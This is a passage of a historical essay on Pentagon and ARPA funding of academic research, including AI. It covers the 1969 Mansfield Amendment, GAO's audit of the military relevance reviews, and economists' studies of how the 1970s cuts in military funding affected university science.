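Most of the people who received ARPA's money remembered it very differently from Edwards's account. The National Research Council concluded that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their institutions' work for the first 10 to 15 years as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". Newell said in 1984 that ARPA had built up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best", and that they had never imagined anything like it. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, goes further and calls this freedom the indispensable part of ARPA's contribution. This freedom narrowed after about 1970, when Congress and the Pentagon began asking for military relevance.

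Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, also describe the researchers as essentially unfettered, but they take the passage almost word for word from the National Research Council's chapter, so it adds little independent testimony. That chapter relies on published accounts and interviews with the leaders of AI centres, whom ARPA had chosen, and makes little use of the agencies' own records. It does not include researchers whom ARPA never funded, who might have described its agenda as rather narrow.

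The wording is also narrow, since research free of *immediate* applications can still address problems that the sponsor expects to need solved in fifteen years. Still, some of the witnesses had no wish to flatter the Pentagon. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and became a critic of the field, wrote that if it was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Minsky reportedly said that money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been more intellectually corrosive. McCarthy came from a communist family and visited the Soviet Union five times during the 1960s, without losing ARPA's support. Haigh sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

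In *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), a history of IPTO, Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill give the officials much more of the credit. They conclude that the office's management shaped its technical achievements as much as the researchers' intentions did. Norberg writes that IPTO's programmes had specific objectives and were not meant as general support for computing. Licklider told another military official that ARPA should fund only research with a good prospect of solving problems that interested the Defense Department.

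The book has its own bias. It began as a Defense Department contract, at the suggestion of IPTO's last director, and Rosenzweig finds it largely uncritical, pointing out that it never discusses how the military used computers in Vietnam. But it draws on interviews with 45 people and examines the office itself, which most of the researchers knew only as a source of money. An official defending a budget would naturally stress military problems, while a professor looking back would stress freedom. Both descriptions could be accurate if IPTO set its goals by choosing groups and equipment, and then mostly left the groups alone. Engelbart's experience suggests it worked roughly this way, since Licklider changed Engelbart's equipment but not the purpose of his research.

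### Industrial policy through the Pentagon

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, has offered another explanation of the freedom at MIT, where his own early research had military funding. He thinks the military did not care what the researchers were doing. In his view, the Pentagon channeled taxpayers' money into the high-technology economy of the future, and the government eventually handed the results to private companies for profit. He considers this the normal form of American industrial policy, with the Pentagon simply a convenient way to fund anything based on electronics.

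The later history of computing gives this some support. Norberg lists time-sharing, computer graphics and networks among the results of IPTO's programmes that companies went on to exploit. But these results don't show what the programmes were originally for, and AI would have been an odd choice for an industrial policy. IBM had considered AI and decided against broad support, and Haigh observes that the field produced nothing with clear commercial potential in its first few decades.

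A study from 1974 contradicts Chomsky more directly. Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, who opposed military research in universities, worked with colleagues to examine every Defense Department contract active at Stanford on 9 February 1971. The 96 research contracts were worth $12.6 million, and the 15 development contracts were worth $1.5 million. The professors saw themselves as pursuing scientific questions for their own sake, but the department's files linked nearly all of the contracts to a military research objective. In one case, the Army described a study of semiconductors as relevant to night-vision devices, and the professor in charge objected that there was absolutely no connection. In another, the Navy supported a particle accelerator to learn about the very large refrigerator that cooled it, and had no apparent use for most of the physics.

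Glantz and Albers concluded that the services had no need to coerce anyone, because they received four to ten times as many proposals as they could fund and picked those that met their needs. If an agency can fund one proposal in five, and a fifth of the proposals happen to suit its purposes, it can fill its whole programme without asking any professor to change topic. Each researcher is then free to choose a topic, but the range of research still follows the sponsor's interests.

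This is a good answer to the claim that the military did not care, but the files are weaker evidence than they first appear. Officials wrote the military descriptions, and the Defense Department acknowledged that its agencies used them to screen projects for relevance. A sympathetic official could therefore have invented a use for research he wanted to fund anyway, much as oceanographers presented their projects as useful to the Navy. The method would also miss much of what happened in AI, because IPTO did most of its selecting when it chose which few laboratories to support. Someone reading the MIT contracts one by one could find very little steering even if that choice had shaped the whole field.

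## The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 and how it was applied

Glantz and Albers read the Stanford contract files in 1971, soon after Congress had required the Defense Department to find a military purpose for each of its research projects. The requirement, Section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, is better known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), dated 19 November, authorised about $7.2 billion for military research, development and testing. Section 203, a single sentence, barred the use of this money "to carry out any research project or study" unless the work had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

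### Protest, waste and dependence

Most accounts connect the amendment with the Vietnam War. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), published in the magazine of Science for the People, an activist group formed during the war, describes how students and scientists confronted colleagues who advised the Pentagon. These critics wanted military money off campus because of what the military was doing. Some conservatives wanted to take federal money away from the same universities for tolerating the protests, as The Harvard Crimson's *campus rocked by politics of war* describes. A separate act, approved one day before Section 203, required universities to withhold NSF money for two years from any student or employee they judged to have seriously disrupted the campus.

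Congress also had an older complaint about waste. In July 1968 the House Appropriations Committee objected that the Pentagon was paying for studies on "a myriad of topics", some with little apparent military use. Since 1954, agencies other than NSF had been under an executive order to keep their basic research close to their missions. *Need to Strengthen Management Control over the Basic Research Program*, an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of government spending, quotes an official history on how the Air Force Office of Scientific Research responded. Its chief wanted the programme to go on as before, and the office managed this through "a skillful exercise in semantics".

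Mansfield himself argued mainly that universities had come to depend too much on the armed services. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reports his statement of early November 1969. He cited NSF figures showing that the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on academic research in fiscal 1970, compared with NSF's $277 million. He called this "a situation that should not continue" and wanted the Pentagon's figure to be no more than 25 per cent of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971.

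If NSF's spending had stayed at $277 million, this goal would have limited the Pentagon to $69 million, a cut of 78 per cent in under two years. To reach the same ratio while keeping the total at $588 million, Congress would have had to raise NSF's spending to $470 million. Mansfield left that choice to the president and his colleagues, and said that a lower total "would not be a national calamity". Section 203 could only take money away from the Pentagon's projects, not give it to NSF.

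Some people already doubted that civilian agencies would make up the difference. Emilio Daddario (1969), a Connecticut congressman whose subcommittee dealt with science, had asked in October whether agencies with practical missions were abdicating their responsibility for academic research. After the amendment passed, he urged that any transfers of projects take several years if necessary. NSF was already short of funds. GAO found two astrophysics proposals that NSF had rejected only for lack of money. In both cases NSF suggested that the scientists try the Air Force, which then paid for the work.

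### Foster's case against a middleman

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, at first expected to change very little. In November his office told Senator J. William Fulbright that the department had long supported only relevant research and that Foster did not expect any new type of review. Mansfield replied that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures".

Foster answered Mansfield at length on 4 December. He disputed the comparison with NSF because the $311 million included a lot of applied research, much of it classified. He also rejected Mansfield's suggestion that NSF could pay for the university research the services needed. He argued that military officials had to follow research closely to pick up useful results early and adjust the programme's goals. Unless NSF staff attended military briefings, visited laboratories and kept up with each service's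 problems, he said, NSF would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman".

The dispute over the figures was hard to settle because the Pentagon and NSF defined basic research differently. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that the Pentagon did no basic research under NSF's definition, which was the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Under his own definition, the Pentagon had spent $39 million on basic physics in fiscal 1969, compared with NSF's $32 million. Including applied physics, materials and electronics brought the Pentagon's total to $236 million.

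ONR's history gives some support to Foster's argument about the middleman. Mina Rees's staff noticed that George Dantzig's mathematics might help with Navy logistics, which an NSF official with no naval contacts could easily have missed. But the Pentagon did not always follow research as closely as Foster claimed. GAO sampled 46 Air Force projects and found that the research office had never obtained some of the scientific reports it was due and had failed to pass others on to possible users in the Air Force. One professor had promised half his time to a project but worked on it for only two months at the start.

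### Reviewing 6,600 projects

On 2 December 1969 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered a review of all current research. Each project's manager had to write a relevance statement explaining how the work served a military function. The services were to end any project that did not pass. Packard also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the doubtful cases. The Academy did not want to judge projects by military relevance rather than scientific merit, at least until the Pentagon had acted on its own.

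Mansfield had expected government auditors to watch over the law, and in April 1970 he asked GAO to check how the department was applying it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (23 June 1970) is the best record of how it did so. The auditors found that the department's leaders had not explained what "direct and apparent" meant or what counted as a "specific" function. Foster's instructions of 29 December acknowledged that there were no clear criteria yet. An official in his office told the auditors in April that there should not be any, because relevance was a matter of individual judgement.

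Each service worked out its own test for which research qualified. The Army's office for university research, in Durham, North Carolina, reasoned that because the Army's capabilities depended on its equipment, any research likely to improve the equipment should qualify. ONR gave its scientific officers a list of nine functions to work into project titles and justifications. Some, such as weaponry and navigation, were fairly specific, but "Navy environment" could cover most of oceanography. The Air Force asked for the function, the Air Force's problem, a description of the research, and the research's likely effect on the problem.

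GAO reported these results:

| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | none |
| All | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% | $8.8 million |

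The $8.8 million was about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The services saved less than that, since $6.6 million of it had already gone to contractors or was for work in military laboratories. They cancelled plans to spend the other $2.2 million.

The effect over several years was larger, because the services usually funded projects one year at a time and then renewed them. The 72 disqualified Air Force projects with fiscal 1970 money had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more. The services also went further than the law required. Section 203 covered only money authorised for fiscal 1970, but 214 of the 434 disqualified projects were not using any of that money.

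The Army's Durham office judged 78 of its 487 projects irrelevant, and Army headquarters reinstated 14 of them, which leaves the 64 in the table. The rest of the Army reported none among its thousand or so projects. The difference may be that only the university projects were remote from military needs. Headquarters told the auditors that Durham had interpreted the law too strictly, but it is at least as likely that the rest of the Army had interpreted it very loosely.

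### How unstable relevance was

The Navy put each project through six levels of review, beginning with the scientific officers who managed it and ending with the Chief of Naval Research. Of 200 projects in general physics, the first two levels disqualified five, and the full review disqualified 47. In astronomy, the first two levels passed all 31 projects, and the chief rejected 13. In nuclear physics, he rejected 29 of 52 because he thought the Navy should study how to control fusion on Earth and leave the study of the universe's energy sources to others. He described relevance as a continuum and said he had stopped where the research was several steps removed from naval needs, though someone else could reasonably have stopped a step earlier or later.

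In the Air Force, thirteen panels, one for each scientific field, found 82 irrelevant projects. Senior officers raised this to 95, and a special committee that re-examined five of the fields raised it to 202. Then the Deputy for Laboratories, a civilian official, reversed about 42 per cent of these decisions. In astronomy he reinstated 73 of 88 rejected projects because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance. He explained that the committee's members came from other sciences and did not know astronomy well enough to see these uses.

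The committee also rejected a project if a single member considered it irrelevant, as the original panels had done. Under this rule the result depends heavily on the size of the panel. If each of n members independently has a probability p of objecting, the project fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a project, the chance of at least one objection would be about 19 per cent for a panel of four and 43 per cent for a panel of eleven, the smallest and largest of the original panels. The members did not judge independently, and the original panels objected to few projects. But the same project could fail before one panel and pass before another even if their members were equally strict.

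Nuclear physics fared much worse than astronomy in the Air Force. The panel passed most of the 27 projects, but higher officials disqualified 26 of them, on which the Air Force had spent about $12 million. The Air Force's published research objectives for 1969 had listed cosmic rays, nuclear structure and high-energy physics as important, but the Deputy for Laboratories now decided that most of this work belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA.

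In Air Force astronomy, the people further from the research seem to have rejected it partly because they did not understand it. The scientific officers may also have been protecting their friends, and the Chief of Naval Research did remark that higher reviewers lacked the officers' enthusiasm. The audit does not show which reviewers were right, because nobody had set the criteria for judging the research.

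### Why projects failed

GAO found two common reasons for disqualifying a project: the problem was not specifically military and a civilian agency was responsible for it, or the research was too far from any application. Many projects were disqualified for both reasons.

The Navy had spent $256,000 over 14 years on animal experiments to see whether dietary minerals could prevent tooth decay. Its reviewers decided that most sailors did not serve long enough for this to help the Navy. The Air Force dropped work on a better rabies vaccine, since rabies is not a military problem, and the National Institutes of Health were already supporting the same investigator's rabies research. The Air Force also dropped a study of whistling swans in Chesapeake Bay. The study's stated purpose was to prevent collisions with aircraft, and the file recorded one such collision, with a civilian plane in 1962.

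The mathematics projects are more informative about how the services chose research before the amendment. For 16 years, the Army had supported a study of Riemann surfaces, which mathematicians use to treat a function with several values as if it had one. Five Army laboratories had accepted the project but commented that it had no direct application to their needs. The Army had funded it because the investigator was very able and the National Academy of Sciences rated the work highly. Army laboratories evaluated proposals for a project on algebraic topology eight times and never indicated that the research mattered to the Army.

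These files count against Glantz and Albers's conclusion from the Stanford contracts that the services funded only what suited their purposes. In these cases the Army was buying good mathematics for its own sake. GAO picked them from the projects that had failed, so they cannot show how common this was. The Stanford evidence is also limited, because the contracts date from about a year after the services had written or rewritten their relevance statements to satisfy Section 203. The military purposes that Glantz and Albers found may have been reasons for choosing some projects and later additions to others.

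### Why ARPA disqualified nothing

ARPA passed all 403 of its projects under Section 203. Its director told the House Armed Services Committee that he and his deputy had already screened the agency's work for military value. When they took over, they wanted to direct ARPA more towards important military research. In late 1967 and early 1968 they asked whether each project could make a real difference to military capability. They had those that could not reviewed and, where possible, turned strongly towards defence. On this account, Section 203 only required ARPA to document what it had already decided about each project.

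If the director was right, ARPA's turn towards military goals began almost two years before Congress acted, and the amendment alone cannot explain the later changes in ARPA's funding of artificial intelligence. He had some reason to exaggerate, because he was defending his budget to a committee that cared about weapons. The audit also suggests a simpler explanation, that ARPA applied an easier test, under which a project needed only one potential military application. ARPA did not list the functions that counted, because its officials thought a clear description of the work would show which function it served. Fewer people reviewed the statements at ARPA than in the services, and contractors sometimes helped write them.

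GAO questioned several of ARPA's behavioural science projects. The largest, at nearly $9.6 million, was a plan by two universities to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. The universities described it as a way to organise data, test theories and make predictions, which sounds like something NSF should fund. ARPA's relevance statement gave several pages of examples of what the tools might do. They might retrieve the depth of a foreign harbour, keep track of spare parts, or help explain why a few American pilots in Korea shot down many aircraft while others shot down none. They might also find patterns in old reports that could have predicted the Cuban missile crisis.

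These uses show how easy the test was to pass, though none is absurd. A general-purpose tool has some use almost anywhere, including in the armed forces, and so does much basic knowledge if one allows enough steps between the research and its use. MacArthur told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project with a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". The word "direct" in Section 203 was presumably meant to limit the number of steps, but the law did not set a maximum. Officials in the services told GAO that they could make nearly any project relevant "by use of the proper phrases".

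The review procedures allowed for rewriting. One of the Navy's three categories was for projects whose title or stated objective did not comply but could be revised to comply. The Air Force had a similar category for relevant work with an inadequate justification. Some of this rewriting must have been honest, since a scientist who never had to explain a military use may well have left out a real one. But a reader could not tell from the finished statement whether the writer had remembered the use or invented it.

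A written statement of military relevance could therefore protect a field. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, a former ONR official, recalls that she stopped recommending projects that lacked a statement of their relevance to the Navy after a congressman declared that the honeymoon with basic research was over. When the cuts came, she says, ONR's Physics Division lost money and its Mathematics Division did not, because the procurement papers described everything in mathematics as relevant. She had left by then and did not see the decision being made. The Army, meanwhile, was disqualifying projects in pure mathematics, although fields such as topology were hardly less useful to the Army than to the Navy.

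A project's chances also depended on which agency was paying. The Air Force disqualified a study of ideological movements in Germany and China because it thought the State Department should pay for such work. ARPA passed a project that tried to forecast wars and alliances from the wealth, size and power of nations, although GAO thought that project might also suit the State Department better. According to GAO, the Air Force also judged a $261,000 project on getting computers to analyse English sentences, a subject close to artificial intelligence, to be insufficiently relevant. ARPA, which provided most of the funding for artificial intelligence, did not disqualify any projects.

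### Choosing where the cuts fell

The Pentagon was short of money for research even without Section 203. MacArthur expected the budget for basic and applied research to fall by 13 to 15 per cent in fiscal 1970, and thought Section 203 would affect less money. A cut of this size to the $379 million for basic research would have been roughly $50 million, more than five times the amount in the disqualified projects.

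Grant Hansen, the Air Force's Assistant Secretary for Research and Development, told Physics Today for its July 1970 article *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* that budget problems had caused the cuts in Air Force research. He explained that the projects that might fail the Section 203 test were worth far less than the Air Force had to save, so it used the test mainly to decide which programmes to reduce. He said it also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover, to move that money to more relevant work.

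If Hansen was right, the amendment had little effect on how much the Air Force cut but considerably affected which projects it cut. Officials might otherwise have trimmed every field by a similar amount or dropped the projects with the weakest scientific results. Section 203 gave them a reason to start with the projects furthest from a weapon or a mission. Hansen may have been playing down Congress's influence, but GAO's figures fit his account.

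Physicists in the affected fields remember the amendment as much more important than the figure of 2 per cent of a budget suggests. *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016) says the amendment ended the support that the Air Force had given gravitation research since 1956. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which tested theories of gravity, was used to pursuing new ideas and telling its military sponsors about the results afterwards. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) says that the amendment ended this freedom and that the group's last paper to credit ONR appeared in 1972. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of a particle theorist, describes university groups scrambling for money from NSF and the Atomic Energy Commission, and a period when academic jobs were very scarce.

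These memories are compatible with the audit because the losses were so uneven. In April 1970 ONR decided to end all of its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics, in addition to the projects it had already disqualified. A nuclear physicist with an Air Force contract was almost certain to lose it, while most chemists and engineers kept theirs. Physicists who lost a contract in 1970 could not easily tell whether the cause was the law or the smaller budget, and "the Mansfield Amendment" became shorthand for both.

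The new atmosphere may also have affected projects that nobody formally rejected. The Air Force research office stopped supporting a scientist's study of attitudes in six developing countries, and GAO quotes the explanation it gave him or her. The office said it now had to show that each project was relevant and would be used, and to guarantee that it "will not invite attack from Congress, the press or the general public". The last condition is unrelated to military usefulness. The study had expired before the Section 203 review, so it is not among the 434.

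### A weaker law within a year

The amendment's strict wording applied to only one fiscal year. In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called it "fraught with danger" for research that national security would need in five to ten years, and in May the House voted to drop it for fiscal 1971. Mansfield and his allies hoped to restore the restriction in the Senate. The House committee was also considering at the time whether to deny defence research money to universities where students had disrupted lectures.

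The law Congress finally passed kept a restriction but made it far easier to meet. Section 204 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), dated 7 October, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", replacing "direct and apparent" with "potential" and dropping "specific". The relationship had to exist only "in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense", so an auditor could no longer easily argue that the department had misjudged it. The new section was broader in one respect, because it covered money from any act, not just the current one.

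In the next section, Congress kept Mansfield's wider aim by declaring that the government should spend more on basic research and distribute a larger share of the money through NSF. This was a statement of opinion and provided no funding. Neither law included his target of 25 per cent, but the administration had by then requested a larger NSF budget for fiscal 1971, partly to rescue good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped.

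The Pentagon soon treated the new wording as no obstacle. George Gamota, who ran its research programme in 1980, said that academics kept asking him whether the Mansfield Amendment had stopped the department from supporting basic research. He answered "No, absolutely not", which Science for the People quotes with disapproval. Yet the department's funding of university research had fallen by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026, *Retreating from Science*), so the change in the law did not bring the money back.

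In 1988 Congress made the 1970 wording permanent, and in the 1990s it loosened the requirement again. The U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally* now requires that the secretary concerned consider a project "of potential interest" to the Defense Department or one of the services, a standard that almost any project could meet.

The relevance statement lasted much longer than the strict test. In January 1970 ARPA began requiring a section on military relevance in every request for a new or extended project, and ONR and the Air Force adopted similar rules. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of Pentagon calls for AI research proposals, finds that applicants for basic research money still improve their chances by describing results that would serve defence. One call for basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things" also offers a route to further money for applied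 work.

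## What happened to university research when military money was withdrawn, from 1970

Section 203 disqualified projects worth about 2 per cent of one year's basic research money, and Congress weakened it within a year. The disqualified projects were far too small to explain why the Pentagon's research contracts with universities fell by nearly 70 per cent in real terms between their late-1960s peak and the mid-1970s. The 70 per cent figure comes from *Retreating from Science*, a study by the economists Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang, which Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* quotes at length.

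### Why the money fell so far

A fall of 70 per cent over seven years works out at about 16 per cent a year. A series of ordinary budget cuts, each only slightly larger than the one Pentagon officials had expected in fiscal 1970, would have been enough to produce it.

Inflation caused part of the 70 per cent fall in the real value of Pentagon funding for university research. American prices rose by roughly half between 1968 and 1975, so the same number of dollars would have bought about a third less research. The Pentagon also cut the number of dollars by a little more than half.

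Explanations for the cuts differ in emphasis. Gross and colleagues stress politics. They write that the consensus behind military funding of universities collapsed during the Vietnam War, and that Congress then restricted what the military could fund and reduced its budget. Julia Menzel's *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026) gives more weight to the Nixon administration, which made what she calls extraordinary cuts to federal science as a whole. The historian Alma Steingart, speaking to Columbia Magazine, attributed the contraction to a worsening economy and a feeling that universities were producing more PhDs than the economy could absorb. Science for the People quotes George Gamota of the Pentagon as saying that relations with universities were healthy up to the early 1960s but had already begun to weaken by the middle of the decade.

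If Gamota was right, the amendment was partly a result of a change already under way. ARPA's directors were already screening their projects for military value in late 1967, two years before Mansfield's amendment passed. But the law could still have done more damage than the 2 per cent suggests, because officials learned from it which research would get them into trouble. Officials who worried about this while their budgets shrank every year would have let the projects furthest from weapons lapse first, and those projects would not appear on a list of disqualified work.

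Some of the fall may also reflect military research moving out of universities rather than ending. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance, in 1973. Both continued their military work. Any count of university contracts that includes such laboratories before they left but not afterwards will overstate how much research was lost.

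### How the economists measured the effects

Gross, Sampat and Zhang compared the parts of the university system that had depended heavily on military money with the parts that had not. So much else went wrong for American science around 1970 that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all the damage to the loss of military money.

They combined about a dozen sources, mostly covering 1960 to 1990. These include individual Defense Department and NSF contracts and grants, university finances, records of scientists and PhD graduates, publications and patents. The most important is NSF's National Register of Scientific and Technical Personnel, which let them identify the university scientists whom the Defense Department was funding in 1970. They used this to measure each scientist's exposure to the coming cuts, then added up the scientists to get a measure for each university and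 field.

As a hypothetical example of the comparison, suppose that in 1970 the Pentagon funded 40 per cent of the scientists at one university and 10 per cent at another. Over the next ten years, the first university's output of PhDs falls by 25 per cent and the second's by 10 per cent. If everything else affected the two equally, the 30-point difference in Pentagon funding explains the 15-point difference in decline. A national recession or a general loss of interest in graduate school would not change this result, because it would affect both universities.

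The economists made this kind of comparison at several levels. The main results, from Gross and colleagues and the passages that Good Science Project reproduces, are these:

| What they compared | What happened where exposure to the cuts was greater |
|---|---|
| Universities and fields | Publications and PhD training declined |
| Early-career scientists | Those with Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry |
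| Countries, field by field | American publications fell relative to other countries' in the fields the Pentagon had traditionally supported |
| Areas of technology | Invention that drew on science declined across the country |
| Defence patents linked to science | They rose at first, then went into a long decline |

They also found that fewer new PhDs went to work in the defence industry. Military patrons had funded university physics partly to secure a supply of physicists, and this evidence suggests that the supply did depend on the money. A sponsor that stopped funding a study of nuclear structure because it was irrelevant to weapons could therefore lose a student who would later have designed weapons.

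Some of the scientists who lost Pentagon funding became more likely to patent, yet invention linked to science fell overall in the exposed technologies. Both can happen if physicists who move to companies patent what they already know, while universities stop producing the papers and students that other inventors would have relied on. Defence patents rose early and fell later, which fits this explanation because a stock of knowledge takes years to run down. This pattern isn't proof, because the defence budget was also changing what companies had reason to invent.

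### Other things that hit the same people

The method assumes that, without the cuts, the universities and fields that relied heavily on military money would have followed the same trend as the rest. That is a strong assumption for the early 1970s, because the fields the Pentagon had favoured also suffered several other setbacks.

The Apollo boom was also ending. According to *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), NASA's budget shrank substantially between its mid-1960s peak and the early 1970s. Space physicists later gave very different accounts of that time. One who finished a doctorate in 1972 wrote that funding was "almost nonexistent" and described teaching high school and then working as a laboratory technician before finding a poorly paid postdoctoral post. Another, who finished in 1975, had joined a group funded mostly by NSF and NASA grants. Where NASA and the Pentagon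 had supported the same departments, a comparison based on Pentagon funding alone would attribute some of the damage from NASA's cuts to the Pentagon's withdrawal.

The draft is another problem, because the end of most graduate deferments discouraged young men from starting doctorates. Physics and engineering had few women, so they stood to lose a larger share of their students than most fields did. The collapse of the job market for physicists would probably have shrunk physics anyway.

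Comparing universities within the same field controls for some other influences, such as the draft and the job market, which affected physics students everywhere. Comparing countries controls for worldwide changes in a field. Neither comparison controls for an American shock that was concentrated in physics and engineering and worst at the universities with the most federal money. The end of Apollo may well have been such a shock.

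Movement between universities can also exaggerate a difference. If one physicist leaves a heavily exposed university for a less exposed one, the gap between the two universities grows by two scientists while the country loses none. American output in the affected fields fell relative to other countries', which suggests that such moves don't explain the whole difference, though part of that fall could reflect other countries catching up. But the findings on young scientists are hard to explain away, because they come from tracking people who lost a particular patron and comparing them with contemporaries who did not.

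According to Menzel, the crash in physics lasted 15 years and was worse than that of the Great Depression, and young scientists left "in droves". Gross and colleagues' comparison with peers supports the part of this account that concerns the Pentagon, but much of what physicists remember happened to all of them, regardless of who had funded their work.

### Less research or different research

None of this settles the argument over Forman's distortion thesis. Gross and colleagues show that fields shrank when military money left, which changed the direction of American science in the sense that the mix of fields changed. Forman's claim was about which questions physicists asked within their field, and counts of papers, people and patents are weak evidence of that. Such data would show no change for a physicist who published three papers a year on microwave devices before 1970 and three a year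 on the early universe afterwards.

Withdrawing military money also would not necessarily undo the effects of providing it. Suppose that military funding did turn physicists from fundamental questions towards devices in the 1950s. By 1970 those physicists had laboratories, students and reputations built around devices, and many would have looked for another sponsor for the same work when the Pentagon withdrew. Military funding could therefore have caused the original shift even if physicists did not return to fundamental questions after losing it.

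Some researchers did move between subjects. *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* (2017) reports that the share of PhD-holders working in American astronomy who had trained as physicists rose from 26 per cent in 1966 to 45 per cent in 1970. The National Research Council projected that physicists would outnumber those with astronomy doctorates within another two years. The newcomers helped to make cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, a larger part of the field.

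*How Dark Matter Came to Matter* connects this migration with a fall in defence funding for physics in the late 1960s. That was probably one cause, but astronomy was also attracting people. Partly because of the space programme, the number of American astronomy departments granting PhDs more than doubled between 1960 and 1970, and their faculty nearly tripled. Departments growing that quickly would have hired physicists even if physics had been prospering. The migration was also well under way before military funding fell most steeply, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the 1970s cuts.

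A better test would use the same records of individual scientists but add the subjects of their papers. It would match the physicists whom the Pentagon funded in 1970 with similar physicists who had civilian funding, and compare what the two groups published over the following decade. If the Pentagon-funded group moved further from its earlier subjects, military money had been keeping some of its members on those subjects. The test would also have to count physicists who left research, since those who cared only about the military topic might have been the first to leave.

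### How far civilian agencies filled the gap

Mansfield had wanted NSF to take over much of the research that the Pentagon gave up. Two thirds of the Pentagon's planned spending on academic research in fiscal 1970 came to about $200 million a year at 1970 prices. To replace that loss alone, NSF would have had to increase its own spending on academic research by nearly three quarters in about five years, after adjusting for inflation.

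The shrinkage that Gross and colleagues found is good evidence that civilian agencies did not fully replace the money, at least not in the same places. If NSF had taken over each lost contract, universities that had relied on the Pentagon should have fared no worse than their neighbours. NSF had little reason to do this because it judged each proposal against all the others in its field. A good former Pentagon project therefore had to compete with good projects that NSF was already turning down for lack of money.

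Military money was easier to replace where it supported a laboratory or a ship, because one agency could transfer the whole facility to another. In 1972 NSF took over from ARPA a group of university materials research laboratories, where physicists, chemists and metallurgists had worked together with shared equipment since 1960. Civilian agencies also took on part of the cost of the submarine Alvin.

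Small groups in subjects such as gravitation had nothing comparable to hand over and had to compete for new grants at the same time as everyone else.

In other fields the Pentagon remained the main federal patron even after the cuts. According to the National Academies, a committee led by Frank Press, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, noted in 1995 that the Defense Department had historically supplied most of the federal money for academic research and training in electrical engineering, computer science, and metallurgy and materials. Because all of science depended on those fields, the committee worried that cuts made for other reasons could damage research that had nothing to do with defence. The withdrawal of the 1970s therefore left a smaller military programme concentrated on the subjects closest to its needs, and university researchers in those subjects still had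 few alternatives to military funding.

### When companies pay instead

Industry was the other possible replacement, and it took many of the scientists who left. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether government research spending crowds out private research or attracts it. They used data on industries in richer OECD countries and on individual French firms. A government might give an industry more money because it is doing well, so they needed changes in funding that were unrelated to the industry's prospects. Defence research budgets often change because of international politics, so the researchers used those changes to predict how much funding each industry would receive.

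They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by very roughly 5 per cent. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $200 million, another $10 million from the government would therefore lead companies to spend about $10 million more.

If the relation also holds when military funding falls, companies would have cut their own research spending as the Pentagon withdrew in the 1970s, instead of replacing its money. This agrees with Gross and colleagues' finding that science-linked invention declined in the most exposed technologies. But most defence research money goes to companies that develop equipment, and a firm with a radar contract has obvious reasons to spend its own money on radar too, and much less reason to match a grant for research in topology.

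In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied researchers at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, using records of everyone paid from research grants, linked to tax data, patents and publications. They identified narrow fields in which total federal funding fell suddenly and temporarily by at least 40 per cent, and compared researchers in those fields with colleagues in the same department and year whose fields had no such cut.

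After a cut, an affected researcher's total funding fell by 14 per cent. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29 per cent, partly offsetting the loss. Publications fell by about 15 per cent, and the missing papers were disproportionately basic and highly cited. The chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80 per cent of its average. The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, although the extra patents tended to be less general and less often cited. These effects all came from researchers who had not won an award recently and so needed new money when the cut came.

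Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies want to own the results. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their work, while contracts with companies tend to give the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents from this research that private firms owned, more than 40 per cent belonged to the firm that had funded the work, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, adds that industry contracts gave sponsors control over the direction of research but did not meaningfully restrict publication. It also found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in universities and less likely to join an established company.

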